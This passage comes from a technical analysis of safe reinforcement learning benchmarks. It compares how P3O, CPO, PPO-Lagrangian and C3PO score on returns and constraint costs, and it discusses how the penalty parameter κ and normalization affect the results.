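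The tasks seem to match across the two later benchmarks. On PointGoal, CPO scored 20.5 at a cost of 28.8 in one and 20.4 at a cost of 28.2 in the other. PPO-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah differed by only 3%. Most of P3O's gap on HalfCheetah must therefore come from how the researchers ran P3O. OmniSafe's code is an obvious possible cause, since it doesn't clip the cost term and its penalty acts mostly as an on/off switch, but different settings could have had the same effect.

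Neither later benchmark includes the original paper's two main tasks, so they can't be used to check its main results. The results may differ because P3O is well suited to AntCircle and PointGather and badly suited to PointGoal. P3O's failure on RacecarCircle makes this explanation less convincing, although that task uses a different robot and a limit of 25 instead of 50.

**The size of κ** is harder to judge because none of these benchmarks varied it for P3O on navigation tasks. C3PO's result on PointGoal offers an indirect test. When a policy is over the limit, C3PO's penalty is identical to P3O's. C3PO finished well over the limit, so Milosevic and colleagues were in effect running P3O with κ = 30 near the end of training. The C3PO run had a return of 23.8 and a cost of 37.9, while the run labeled P3O, with a recommended κ of 20, had a return of 5.7 and a cost of 17.1.

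The cost doubled, although a larger κ should have lowered it. Either the two implementations scale the penalty differently, so that κ = 30 in one is weaker than κ = 20 in the other, or C3PO's slower approach to the limit gave the agent time to learn to reach goals before the penalty dominated the loss. Running C3PO's code with w = 1 would distinguish these explanations, because it turns the loss into P3O's and leaves everything else unchanged. The scaling would be responsible if the return stayed near 24, and the slower approach would be responsible if it fell to about 6.

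Lee and colleagues ran the only direct test of normalization, on ANYmal C. Normalization made κ much easier to choose, but at the values of κ that got below one violation per episode, P3O's reward was the same with and without it. Nobody has run the same comparison on PointGoal, where P3O has the most room to improve.
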